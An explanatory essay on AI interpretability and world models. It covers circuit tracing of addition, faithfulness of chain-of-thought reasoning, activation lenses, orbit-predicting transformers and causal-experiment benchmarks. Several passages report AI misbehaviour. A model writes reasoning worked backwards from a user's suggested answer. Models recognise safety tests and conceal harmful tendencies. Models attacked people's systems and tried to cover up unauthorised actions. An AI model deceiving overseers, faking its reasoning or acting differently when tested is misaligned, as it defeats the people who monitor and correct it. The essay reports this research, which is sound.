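The numbers in the middle column are the researchers' rough labels for features that each respond to a range, so "near 57" and "near 60" both cover 59. Of the numbers that end in 5, 95 is the closest to 92. The next closest is 85, which is the answer a child gets by forgetting to carry the 1. The model doesn't need to carry, because the size estimate already rules out 85. If the model does in effect pick the closest candidate, its estimate can be off by almost 5 without making the answer wrong.

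The last-digit path works like the addition table that children memorise. Its 100 ordered pairs of last digits cover all 10,000 sums, so the model can add numbers whose sum it has never seen. The model is therefore doing more than recalling which answers tend to follow which questions, although the size path is too approximate to count as applying a rule to symbols.

The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in text that isn't about arithmetic. In one example, the model had to give the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding the volume number to 1959, the year before the journal began, gives 1995. When the team replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. The 6-and-9 feature was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period that started at minute 6 was due to last 38 or 39 minutes. The model had therefore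 learned something about addition that it could use outside arithmetic problems. Researchers still don't know how it recognises that a citation calls for addition.

The result of an addition can also be an intermediate step. Given the line of code `assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==`, the model correctly produces 27. The features for 4 + 5 make the model more likely to write 9, but other features, which detect the multiplication, use the 9 to reach 27.

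### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and even in those they think they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. When Anthropic published the paper, it said that understanding the circuits took a person a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words.

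The error nodes are another gap, since they affect the output but nobody can interpret them. Without them, a replacement model reproduces the original poorly. In Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, the best replacement model reached 59% token accuracy, with 79 features active at a time, which Goodfire calls consistent with Anthropic's results. The error nodes make up the difference for the prompt under study by inserting numbers that the features don't explain.

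The graphs also take the attention patterns from the original model as given, so they can show what the model did with information from an earlier token, but not why it attended to that token.

The interventions are only a partial safeguard, because part of the test is circular. The procedure holds the earlier layers at values that guarantee some of the predicted effects. The team therefore puts most weight on changes in the model's output, such as 1995 becoming 1998.

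### Rules of thumb or rotation

Researchers who have studied arithmetic in open models describe it in ways that sound incompatible. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J and two sizes of Llama 3 on short problems such as "226 − 68 =". In the smaller Llama model, every whole number up to 1,000 is a single token, so the model does not receive the digits separately, as a child does on paper.

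The team used activation patching to find which parts of the model were important. While the model worked on 226 − 68, they replaced one part's activation with its activation from another problem, such as 21 + 17. If this made 158 less likely or 38 more likely, the part was important. Very few attention heads were important, and they copied the numbers and the operator to the last position in the prompt. Neurons in the second half of the network then produced the answer at that position.

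The team then kept these parts, set everything else to its average activation, and measured how highly the model still scored the right answer relative to its top-scoring answer:

faithfulness = (score with the circuit − score with everything averaged) / (full model's score − score with everything averaged)

The circuit's faithfulness averaged 0.96 for the smaller Llama model, where 1 would mean that the circuit does as well as the whole model. This figure covers only problems that the model got right. Within the circuit, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of them, were enough for high faithfulness.

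Many of these neurons follow simple rules. One is active when a subtraction's result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to a property of one of the two numbers, and often pass this information to later layers without favouring an answer. Many neurons each raise the score of 158 slightly, and none works it out alone. Nikankin and colleagues wrote a program to match neurons with rules, counting a match if the problems that activated the neuron overlapped enough with those that fitted the rule. For each operation, the program matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons. The researchers call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorised answers.

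In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark describe addition as rotation, much like the algorithm in the small network that adds on a clock face. They studied three models, including GPT-J, and found that each represents numbers on a helix. One coordinate grows steadily with the number, and the others go round circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers. To add two numbers, the model combines their positions into the position of the sum. For 36 and 59, the positions in turns of each circle are:

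| Circle repeats every | 36 | 59 | Sum | Numbers at that position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Odd numbers |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 (a full turn) | Multiples of 5 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 (after a full turn) | Numbers ending in 5 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 95, 195, 295 and so on |

The steadily growing coordinate then separates 95 from 195. Kantamneni and Tegmark altered the models' activations to confirm that the helix affects the answers, but they did not establish exactly how the neurons combine two positions into a third.

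The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds whenever a number ends in 5 implements a rule of thumb, and its activity also repeats every ten numbers, like a position on one of the circles. Claude's last-digit path fits either description. Nikankin and colleagues accept that an earlier finding of such periodic patterns was significant, but consider them only part of a more complex mechanism.

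The remaining disagreement is over whether the neurons follow a single plan. If the helix fully explains how the model adds, someone who understood it could predict which rules the neurons follow, whereas a full explanation of a pure bag of heuristics would have to list the rules. About 45% of the neurons that matter for a given operation matter only for that operation. This is some evidence for the bag of heuristics, but different neurons could still use the same helix. Both teams studied GPT-J, so the disagreement isn't simply a difference between models.

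### How far the model's own account can be trusted

Claude's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 partly matches how it computed the answer. The model did combine the 6 and the 9 to get a 5, as it said. But the explanation mentions carrying a 1, which does not appear in the graph, and leaves out the model's estimate of the sum's size. Lindsey and colleagues checked whether the model had switched methods for this conversation, and found the same kinds of features as when it was given only the sum.

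They attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but it learned to add through whatever changes to its weights improved its answers, so its explanation need not match its method.

In this conversation, the explanation came after the answer and could not have influenced it. A chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, can influence the answer because the model reads its own text as it goes along. Lindsey and colleagues found that such reasoning was sometimes faithful and sometimes not:

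- When the model needed the square root of 64, it wrote 8, and the graph showed that it had calculated this.
- When it needed the cosine of 23,423, it wrote down a value, but the team found no evidence in the graph of a real calculation.
- When it needed the same cosine and the user had suggested that the final answer was 4, it worked backwards. It was about to multiply the cosine by 5, so it wrote 0.8, which is 4 divided by 5. The true value, for an angle in radians, is about 0.755.

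When the team changed the suggested answer in the last case, the written calculation always changed to reach the new suggestion. In the square root problem, the model second-guessed itself somewhat when given a wrong suggestion, but still reached the right answer. The graph did not show why the model used the suggestion, because that depends on attention.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, an October 2025 paper listed in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, also found evidence that models can report some of what happens inside them. In its main experiment, researchers added a concept's pattern to a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an unusual thought. Correct answers were hard to explain as guesses, because the researchers had chosen the concept and never mentioned it in the prompt. But Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept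 only about 20% of the time under the best conditions, which is too rarely for people to rely on such reports.

### Reading words from the middle of a model

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), also from Anthropic, looks for what a model could report, without asking the model. It introduces the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that an activation in the middle of a model would tend to make the model produce, immediately or later.

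The method works on the residual stream. At the last layer, the model multiplies this running list of numbers by a fixed table, W_U, to get a score for every token. An older method, the logit lens, applies the same table to earlier layers. It gives uninterpretable results in the early ones, because they do not represent information in the format of the last layer. The Jacobian lens adds a translation step:

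1. The researchers calculate how a small change to each number in the residual stream at layer ℓ would change each number at the last layer, for the same token and all later ones. The resulting table of slopes is called a Jacobian.

2. They average these tables over many positions in 1,000 texts, which gives one table, J, for each layer.

3. To read a new activation h, they multiply it by J and then treat the result as if it came from the last layer:

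   lens(h) = softmax(W_U × norm(J × h))

Here norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

The averaging separates what an activation generally tends to make the model say from its effect in one text. Suppose a change in some direction raises the score for "Texas" by 2, 1 and 3 in three texts, and changes the score for "Austin" by 5, 0 and −2. The averages are 2 and 1, so the lens output for this direction is mainly "Texas", although the change raised the score for "Austin" more in the first text.

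The lens often produces words that are in neither the prompt nor the answer. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens produced "halfway" and "done". It also showed that models had recognised a bug in some code, or hidden instructions in search results. In some safety tests the words included "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognised that it was being tested. When the researchers removed the representations of these words, the model sometimes showed harmful tendencies that it had otherwise concealed.

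The researchers argue that these representations act as a workspace that the model uses both to reason and to report. A model with its workspace suppressed can still write fluently and understand its input, but it struggles with more complex reasoning. The researchers also trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, and removing the new representations undid most of the improvement. This supports the idea that a model reasons partly with the representations it uses to report.

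If so, self-reports can be accurate about what is in the workspace. But most of a model's processing happens outside it, and that may well include the two paths that add 36 and 59.

The lens is an approximation. It identifies only single-token concepts unless the researchers extend it, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic requested, stresses that the set of representations the lens picks out is not the model's actual "cognitive space".

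Some of the noise comes from the averaging. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026, *Circuits Updates*) sort the activations into clusters, calculate a table for each cluster and combine the tables. In practice this mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings. Their version of the lens more reliably finds the intermediate concepts a model uses in its reasoning.

### Two laboratories change their aims

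On 1 December 2025, Neel Nanda and seven colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They announced that the team had stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks and now preferred problems where partial understanding could make advanced AI safer.

The team was disappointed by the progress of reverse-engineering, including its own. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, whose errors showed no sign of going away. It also had no clear way to tell how much a smaller error would help, since a description that is 5% less wrong might be no more useful. Ablations were hard to interpret because when researchers remove one part of a model, other parts compensate for it. Most existing methods also worked poorly on the behaviour that now mattered, in which large models reason at length and act in complicated environments.

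*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives an example of the work the team would rather do. In Anthropic's existing safety tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 0% rate of misaligned behaviour, but it had also become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's activations that represented this recognition and subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. They did this with a very incomplete understanding of the model, and the direction that worked best came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders, which researchers had worked on for years, did no better.

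The DeepMind team now wants researchers to judge their methods by tasks like this one, and to try simple methods first. It sees reverse-engineering as one bet among several, and doesn't say that it is useless or should stop. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, from the project behind OpenAI's sparse transformers, defends the original goal. It argues that a mechanistic understanding makes it much easier to work out what is going on, and that researchers are still finding simpler and more faithful circuits.

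A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. The team's main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them into readable components and describing how these interact. It now concentrates on research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on broader studies of how models think and generalise.

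One reason is that Claude and other models have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators need to know why a model acted as it did, and the model's own explanation may not be accurate.

The other reason is that models can do more without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. People who read a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour may therefore miss more of it. Anthropic's team wants to monitor the activations instead, which doesn't require a complete account of the model.

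## A network trained on planetary orbits: prediction without the law

Researchers can also study a network by giving it a new task and seeing how it generalises, without reading its activations. Vafa, Chang and colleagues did this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) with a transformer that predicts the paths of planets. They wanted to know whether it had learned a world model, an internal representation of the state and rules of the system it predicts.

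Planets suit this question because astronomers could predict them well before they knew the rules. In the early 17th century Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between any two bodies:

F = G × m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Kepler's ellipses follow from this law, which also applies to many problems besides orbits, such as the tides.

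### Good orbits, bad forces

Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets, and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so that a position became a pair of tokens, and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position. Its predictions for solar systems it had never seen were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999.

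The team then fine-tuned the network, which means training it further on a new task. It now had to output the force on each planet in our own solar system, with 1% of the true forces as examples. Its answers were poor. They also fine-tuned it on thousands of other solar systems to output only the strength of the force, and used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find out what law its answers followed. They repeated the search on five random samples of its answers:

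| Sample | Formula that best fitted the network's forces |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the five formulas leave out distance altogether, and the network probably doesn't compute any of the five. The search always returns a formula, and if the numbers follow no simple law, small differences between samples can lead to very different formulas. But the search itself works, since it found Newton's law in all five samples when the team gave it forces from a simple method that used the true masses, positions and velocities to look up the two most similar known cases.

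They also ran a small test on three language models: OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them, and had to estimate the strength at the rest. The prompt did not say that these values were forces. Most of the estimates were poor, although the models' training text must have contained Newton's law many times.

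### The inductive bias probe

A network might do badly on forces for some incidental reason, so Vafa and colleagues also designed a more general test. As the two XOR networks showed, a set of examples does not settle the answer for a new input. A learner has to extrapolate, and its tendency to extrapolate in one way instead of another is called its inductive bias. If a network has learned Newton's world model, it should extrapolate from the quantities that matter in Newton's mechanics. The test, which they call an inductive bias probe, has five steps:

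1. The researchers choose a world model and write down its state, which is everything that determines what happens next. For a planet and its sun, they use six numbers that describe the relative position, the relative velocity and the masses.

2. They invent 100 small tasks. In each task, the right answer is a randomly weighted sum of the six numbers, and there are 100 examples.

3. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on each task and run all 100 copies on the same new inputs.

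4. For pairs of these inputs, they measure how similar the copies' answers are.

5. They repeat the test with a reference model that receives the six numbers directly. If the network extrapolates from Newton's state, inputs that get similar answers from the reference model should also get similar answers from the network.

The idea is easiest to see when every answer is 0 or 1. Suppose that inputs A and B are two different sequences of moves that lead to the same position in a board game, and that C leads to another position. Each task assigns a random 0 or 1 to every position. Four copies of a network might answer like this:

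| Copy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A learner that used the position would always give A and B the same answer, and would give A and C the same answer only about half the time, by chance. This network's answers agree in three copies out of four for both pairs, so it isn't extrapolating from the position.

The orbit network did poorly on the full test. It often gave similar answers for planets in very different states and different answers for planets in nearly the same state. Another network, trained on simpler systems of two bodies with similar masses, produced much the same result.

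### Bins, ellipses and forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the orbit network's failure to learn the law of gravitation to the way it received its data. The bins are separate labels, like the numbers in the network that adds on a clock face, so the network starts with no information that bins 3,500 and 3,501 are neighbours. They examined the network that Vafa's team had published and found that it had only partly learned the order of the bins. The best linear readout of a coordinate from the embedding table had an R² of 0.86, and points on a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. The network would need accurate distances to apply the law, because gravitational force depends on distance.

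They therefore trained new transformers on coordinates without bins. Small errors built up quickly when these networks predicted many steps ahead, but adding noise to the inputs during training largely cured that. The networks then predicted orbits better than networks that used bins. What they represented internally depended on how many past positions they could use. The table gives the R² of the best linear readout:

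| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

With 100 positions, the network mainly represents the ellipse, as Kepler did, and can predict by continuing the curve. With two positions it represents the force, which is all it needs, because Newton's mechanics gives the next position from the last two. For a short time step Δt,

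next ≈ 2 × current − previous + acceleration × Δt²

Suppose a planet circles the sun at distance 1, with units chosen so that its acceleration is also 1, and that the time step Δt is 0.2. Its previous position was (0.980, −0.199) and it is now at (1, 0). Without the sun's pull, it would move next to (1.020, 0.199). The pull shifts that position 0.04 to the left, to (0.980, 0.199), which is on the circle.

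The network with the longer memory, which used Kepler's method, made better predictions than the one that used Newton's, because noise in any one position matters less when there are 100 of them. The force appeared clearly only because the researchers knew that Newton's law needs two positions and removed the other 98. They speculate that a network that uses forces would cope better with situations unlike its training data. This seems plausible, because if something knocked a planet off course, its earlier positions would lie on the old ellipse, but two positions after the knock would be enough to calculate the new path. Their experiments did not test this. All their planets also orbited the same sun, so the networks never had to work out a star's mass.

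### Whether the test destroyed what it measured

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, object to the fine-tuning. It changes the network's weights, so it may erase the knowledge that the test is meant to find. They repeated the orbit experiment, but left the trained network unchanged and fitted a linear probe to its activations. On 50 sets of solar systems unlike those in training, they compared each method's output with the true force:

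| Method | Correlation with the true force |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuning only the last layer | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 |

The fine-tuned network represented speed and distance less well than before, but mass as well as ever. The researchers attribute this to the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. In a simulation of exploding stars, fine-tuning misled in the opposite direction, by making the original networks seem to have learned more than they had. Those networks predicted the explosions badly, and a linear probe found almost nothing in them, but the fine-tuned version reached a correlation of 0.71 because it had learned the task from the fine-tuning examples.

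A correlation of 0.91 still leaves about a sixth of the variation in the force unexplained, and the probe's average error was 24.5%. Symbolic regression on the probe's output found a 1/r² term, as in Newton's law, plus a leftover expression that depends on distance and mass. So the network contains a rough version of the force, much like Liu's networks with a long memory. Liu and colleagues found a poor map of space in the embedding table, while Internò and colleagues found the force in a much later layer, so the layers in between may have corrected some of the map's errors.

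None of this shows that the network uses the force to predict orbits, since a probe can read quantities that a network doesn't use. Neither of the later studies altered a network's internal representation of the force to see whether the predicted orbit changed, the way researchers altered the depth map in Stable Diffusion. The evidence so far suggests that the orbit network holds approximate information about forces but does not rely on it when it learns something new. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa says that his team asked only whether AI models have so far progressed from prediction to a world model, not whether they can.

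### Seeing, doing and imagining

An ellipse describes the path a planet follows. Knowing the force on the planet, we can also work out where it would go if something changed. The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of such questions: association, intervention and counterfactual. Suppose air pressure is low on 30% of days and a barometer always shows it correctly. Storms follow on 80% of low-pressure days and 10% of other days.

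| Level | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Association | The needle reads low. How likely is a storm? | 0.8 |
| Intervention | Someone forces the needle low. How likely is a storm? | 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31 |
| Counterfactual | Yesterday the needle read low and a storm came. Would it have come if someone had held the needle high? | Yes |

Forcing the needle low breaks its link with the pressure, so the chance of a storm is 0.31, the same as on any day when we haven't looked at the barometer. A program trained to predict storms from readings would learn that the chance is 0.8 when the needle is low, but it would have no way to learn that the chance is 0.31 when someone has forced it low. Its records would look the same if barometer needles caused storms, in which case forcing the needle low would bring a storm 80% of the time. More records of the same kind would not help, because finding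 the right answer requires someone to move the needle or already know how barometers work.

Counterfactual questions can be harder still, such as whether yesterday's storm, which came at low pressure, would have come if the pressure had been high. Even if we could control the pressure, we would learn from experiments only that storms come on 10% of high-pressure days and 80% of low-pressure days. We would not learn whether the days with a storm at high pressure would also have had one at low pressure. If all of them would, the probability that yesterday's storm would still have come is 0.1/0.8, or 0.125. If none of them would, it is 0.

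### Taxi routes through an impossible Manhattan

In an earlier study, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues tested what happens to a good predictor when someone interferes. They trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, each with a start, a destination and a list of turns. One network trained on shortest routes, and another on random walks through the streets. Nearly all the turns the networks predicted were legal, and the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new trips.

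Legal turns are weak evidence that a network has learned a map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random and stores nothing about the board makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

They therefore tested whether a network allows exactly the same continuations after two routes that lead to the same corner and have the same destination, as it should. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 and the one trained on random walks scored 0.50. They also tried to draw the street map implied by the second network's routes. It contained streets running in impossible directions and others that would have to pass over the buildings and roads between two corners. When they added random errors to correct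 routes at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

They then added detours, by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with another legal turn. The table shows the share of trips that still followed a valid route to the destination:

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
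| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

A detour is an intervention in Pearl's sense, because it sets the next turn from outside. The training data probably matters so much here because shortest routes never show a driver off course, while random walks are full of odd turns. The table also shows that a network can evidently have an untidy map and still navigate well. The network behind the strange map was the one that coped well with detours, although it failed to recognise many pairs of equivalent routes. This weakens a popular reading of the study, in which the strange map explains why the directions fail.

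### A board inside a move predictor

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from Othello, a game in which two players place discs on a 64-square board and turn over each other's discs. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without showing it a board or the rules. A probe could recover the state of the board from the transformer's activations. When they altered the activations so that, according to the probe, a disc had changed colour, the transformer's predictions changed to the moves that would be legal on the altered board.

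The experiment goes further than reading the force from the orbit network, because it shows that the game network uses its board to choose moves. That result concerns causes inside the network. Whether the network represents the causes at work in the game is a separate question, but the experiment is relevant to it because the altered board didn't match the moves the network had received.

Vafa and colleagues included Li's networks in their 2024 tests. A network trained on computer-generated games recognised when different openings led to the same board, and it played nearly perfect games despite detours. One trained on championship games failed at both, although the two networks had scored about equally on the older tests. As with the taxis, the more varied training data produced the better world model.

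The inductive bias probe gave a less favourable result in 2025. The transformer in that study had trained on 20 million games, and 99.9% of its preferred moves were legal. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for treating different boards differently. A copy that had never trained on games scored 0.71 and 0.84. But these scores seem to understate the benefit of training on games, because the trained model did much better in another test from the same study. After fine-tuning to judge which player had more discs, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the untrained copy.

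Vafa and colleagues found a likely reason for the poor scores. Their networks tended to treat two boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. When the team fine-tuned one network to draw the board, the network often got some discs wrong but still drew a board with the same legal moves as the real one. Training a network only to predict moves does little to make it represent more than which moves are legal.

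### Causal parrots and texts about experiments

Language models learn from text, which contains many causal claims. In *Causal Parrots* (2023), Zečević, Willig and colleagues argue that this is why language models sometimes answer causal questions correctly. On their account, a model picks up correlations between causal facts. It may have read many times that barometers do not cause storms, and learned that these words go together. It can then give the right answer about forcing the needle without being able to work it out. They conclude that language models cannot be causal and only recite causal knowledge, like parrots. In their tests, the models of 2023 were weak even at reciting it.

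Their argument is right that a model never moves a barometer's needle during training. But the training data can include the results of interventions as well as associations of the kind found in weather records. Suppose a report describes 100 days on which someone forced the needle low, and storms came on 31 of them. A reader can learn the answer to an intervention question from this report without touching a barometer. Much scientific and everyday writing reports interventions, from drug trials to complaints that restarting the computer did not help. A model trained on such text learns passively, but partly from other people's interventions.

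A model may only be repeating results it has read, and to rule that out, researchers need causal systems that no text describes. In 2023, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues trained agents in small artificial environments, purely by imitation, on records of an expert that first experimented to find out what caused what and then used the answer. When the agents could act for themselves, they carried out experiments and used causal links that had never appeared in their training data. Agents can therefore learn how to investigate causes from passive data alone, provided that the data includes examples of good experiments and the agents can act after training.

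### What a robust agent must have learned

Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved a stronger result in 2024. An agent that makes nearly the best possible decisions under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. If its decisions are perfect, the causal model is exact.

Suppose an agent uses the barometer to decide whether to carry an umbrella, which is worthwhile if the chance of a storm is above 0.5. When the needle reads low in the normal way, the chance is 0.8, so the agent should take the umbrella. When the agent learns that someone has jammed the needle, the chance is 0.31, so it should leave the umbrella at home. An agent that had learned only the association between low readings and storms would carry the umbrella both times. An outsider could work out the probabilities and the direction of the causes by observing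 how the agent's choices vary over many such changes, so this information must be somewhere in the agent.

The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The agent is told what has changed.
- The changes include interventions on all the variables that matter to the decision, and mixtures of such interventions.
- The decision does not itself affect those variables, just as carrying an umbrella does not affect the weather.
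- The best decision depends on the state of the environment. If it never rained, an agent could leave the umbrella at home without learning anything.

The theorem doesn't establish whether any existing network is robust enough for the conclusion to apply. The taxi network trained on shortest routes isn't, since it failed on most trips when there was a 10% chance of detours. The theorem also doesn't identify where in an agent the causal model is, or show that a person could read it.

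A later theorem by Richens and others holds that any sufficiently general agent that pursues goals must learn a world model. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) discusses this theorem and reports experiments showing that an agent that isn't general may need little of such a model. The experiments tested three kinds of agent on simple simulated tasks, such as swinging up a pendulum. Each agent contained a part that predicts how an action will change the situation. Some of the agents that learned from camera images scored well even though these predictions went wrong after only a few steps.

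The team then removed everything else one of these agents had learned about its task and had it plan from its predictions alone. Its score dropped sharply on two of the three tasks with camera images, because the removed parts had been making up for the bad predictions. An agent can therefore succeed at the task it trained on even if its explicit world model is mostly wrong, which is compatible with both theorems.

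### Present models as experimenters

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark published in October, provides the most direct recent evidence about language models. Its main part describes a failing system with about 25 controls, such as a greenhouse or a data centre. An agent has 15 experiments to find out what is wrong and recommend a repair. A program assigns the causal role of each control at random, so a model can't succeed by recalling what it has read about greenhouses. Correlations are often misleading too. In some systems, an agent that relied on the existing records would turn a control up when the repair is to turn it down.

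To pass, an agent had to recommend a repair that recovered at least 90% of the possible improvement and give a mostly correct account of the causes. GPT-6 Astra passed in 43% of the systems, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open models passed in fewer than 4%. The models did much better in another part of the benchmark, where they answered specific causal questions and could collect data to do so. Nine of the 17 models tested got at least 96% of the basic questions right with at least one version of the agent software. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the best at these causal questions, but almost never passed the repair test.

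The best current models can answer questions about interventions in systems that no text describes, so they do more than repeat text. They are much less reliable when they have to decide which interventions to try. The GPT-6 models tested the right controls in the right direction in about 90% of cases, but they tried a repair that worked in only about half. In the others, they had most often missed a second control or the right setting. No model repaired more than 6% of the systems that had two independent causes. Part of the difficulty was memory, since an agent normally saw only its latest result and its own notes. When GPT-6 Astra could see its full history, its pass rate rose from 41% to 56%.

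A very simple program, which ranks the controls by their correlation with the system's output and tests them in turn, repaired 51% of the systems, compared with 53% for GPT-6 Astra. The program was poor at explaining the causes, and the models had trouble with this too. Only 55% of their working repairs came with a correct explanation.

Recent evidence on counterfactuals is more limited. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark on which language models did barely better than chance at formal counterfactual questions. Those models are now old, so the result may no longer hold.

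### Whether prediction is enough

Some writers think that a good predictor needs no readable law. In 2009 the AI researchers Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira described how Google had improved its search results mainly by collecting far more data than anyone before, and less by inventing better algorithms. The writer David Weinberger went further in a 2021 essay for Aeon, arguing that machine learning works because it does without generalisations that people can understand. It combines huge numbers of particulars, each with a small effect. To Weinberger, its success suggests that the world itself is "the real black box".

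The orbit network is a counterexample to the last step. It predicts almost perfectly and nobody can read a law in it, yet the planets follow a short, readable law. An unreadable predictor can succeed whether or not there is a simple rule to find, so its success is not evidence that there is none. Weinberger does not deny that such laws exist. He argues that they explain little about a motorway pile-up or the leaves on a path, where too many things affect one another, and the orbit study does not count against that. Communications of the ACM's *Bitwise* similarly argues that we need machine learning only for things so complex that we have no good model of them, such as human behaviour, and not for physical laws.

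Even there, whether prediction is enough depends on what people want to do with it. A search engine can do well by predicting which pages people will choose, as long as their habits stay much the same. Weinberger's own example requires more. He imagines DeepMetab, a system trained to predict how the human body responds, which doctors and patients would use to ask "What if?" questions about interventions. In ordinary health records, people who take a drug for high cholesterol may well have more heart attacks than people who don't, because doctors prescribe it to those already at risk. A system that had learned only this association would predict heart attacks accurately but give dangerous advice about the drug.

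Experiments can provide the remedy even without a law that people can read. David Krakauer, the president of the Santa Fe Institute, describes a growing split between understanding and prediction, but experiments are a third option because they can work without being understood. The simple program in the ACED study repaired half the systems by trying things out, without a good account of why its repairs worked. Doctors also prescribed aspirin for more than 70 years before anyone found out how it relieves pain. They could rely on it because people had taken it and felt better, which is evidence of what the drug does and not only a prediction.

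## A machine-checked proof: a result that can be verified without reading the prover

Mathematicians can rely on a proof without understanding the person or program that found it, because they can check every step. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a proof that settles how many operations the Fourier transform needs in a standard theoretical model, along with a version that a computer can check. People can know that the theorem is true without reading the network behind such a proof, which is as unreadable as any other network.

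### The cost of a Fourier transform

The Fourier transform turns n samples of a signal, such as a sound, into the strengths of n waves that add up to it. MRI scanners, phones and audio software use it. Each output is a weighted sum of all n samples, so computing the outputs one at a time takes about n² operations. In 1965 James Cooley and John Tukey published the fast Fourier transform (FFT), which takes about n log n operations by reusing intermediate results.

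A close relative called the Walsh-Hadamard transform shows how. For four numbers a, b, c and d, its outputs are

a + b + c + d, a − b + c − d, a + b − c − d and a − b − c + d

Each output takes three additions or subtractions, which makes 12. But if we first work out a + b, a − b, c + d and c − d, each output takes only one more step, such as (a + b) − (c + d). The total is now eight, or n log n for n = 4. (The logarithm here is the number of times n can be halved before it reaches 1.)

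Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, describes the model that the new theorem covers. A linear circuit starts from the samples, and each of its gates forms a weighted sum of two values that are already available. The weights can be any constants, the circuit can use a value as often as it likes, and its cost is the number of gates. The theorem has two halves:

- Every circuit for the Fourier transform has at least a constant times n√(log n) gates.
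- For any ε above zero, however small, some circuit needs only about n(log n)^(1/2 + ε) gates.

For n = 1,048,576, which is 2²⁰, the logarithm is 20 and its square root is about 4.47. If we ignore constants and the tiny ε, the counts are:

| Method | Formula | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Each output separately | n² | About 1.1 trillion |
| FFT | n log n | 20,971,520 |
| New result | n√(log n) | About 4,690,000 |

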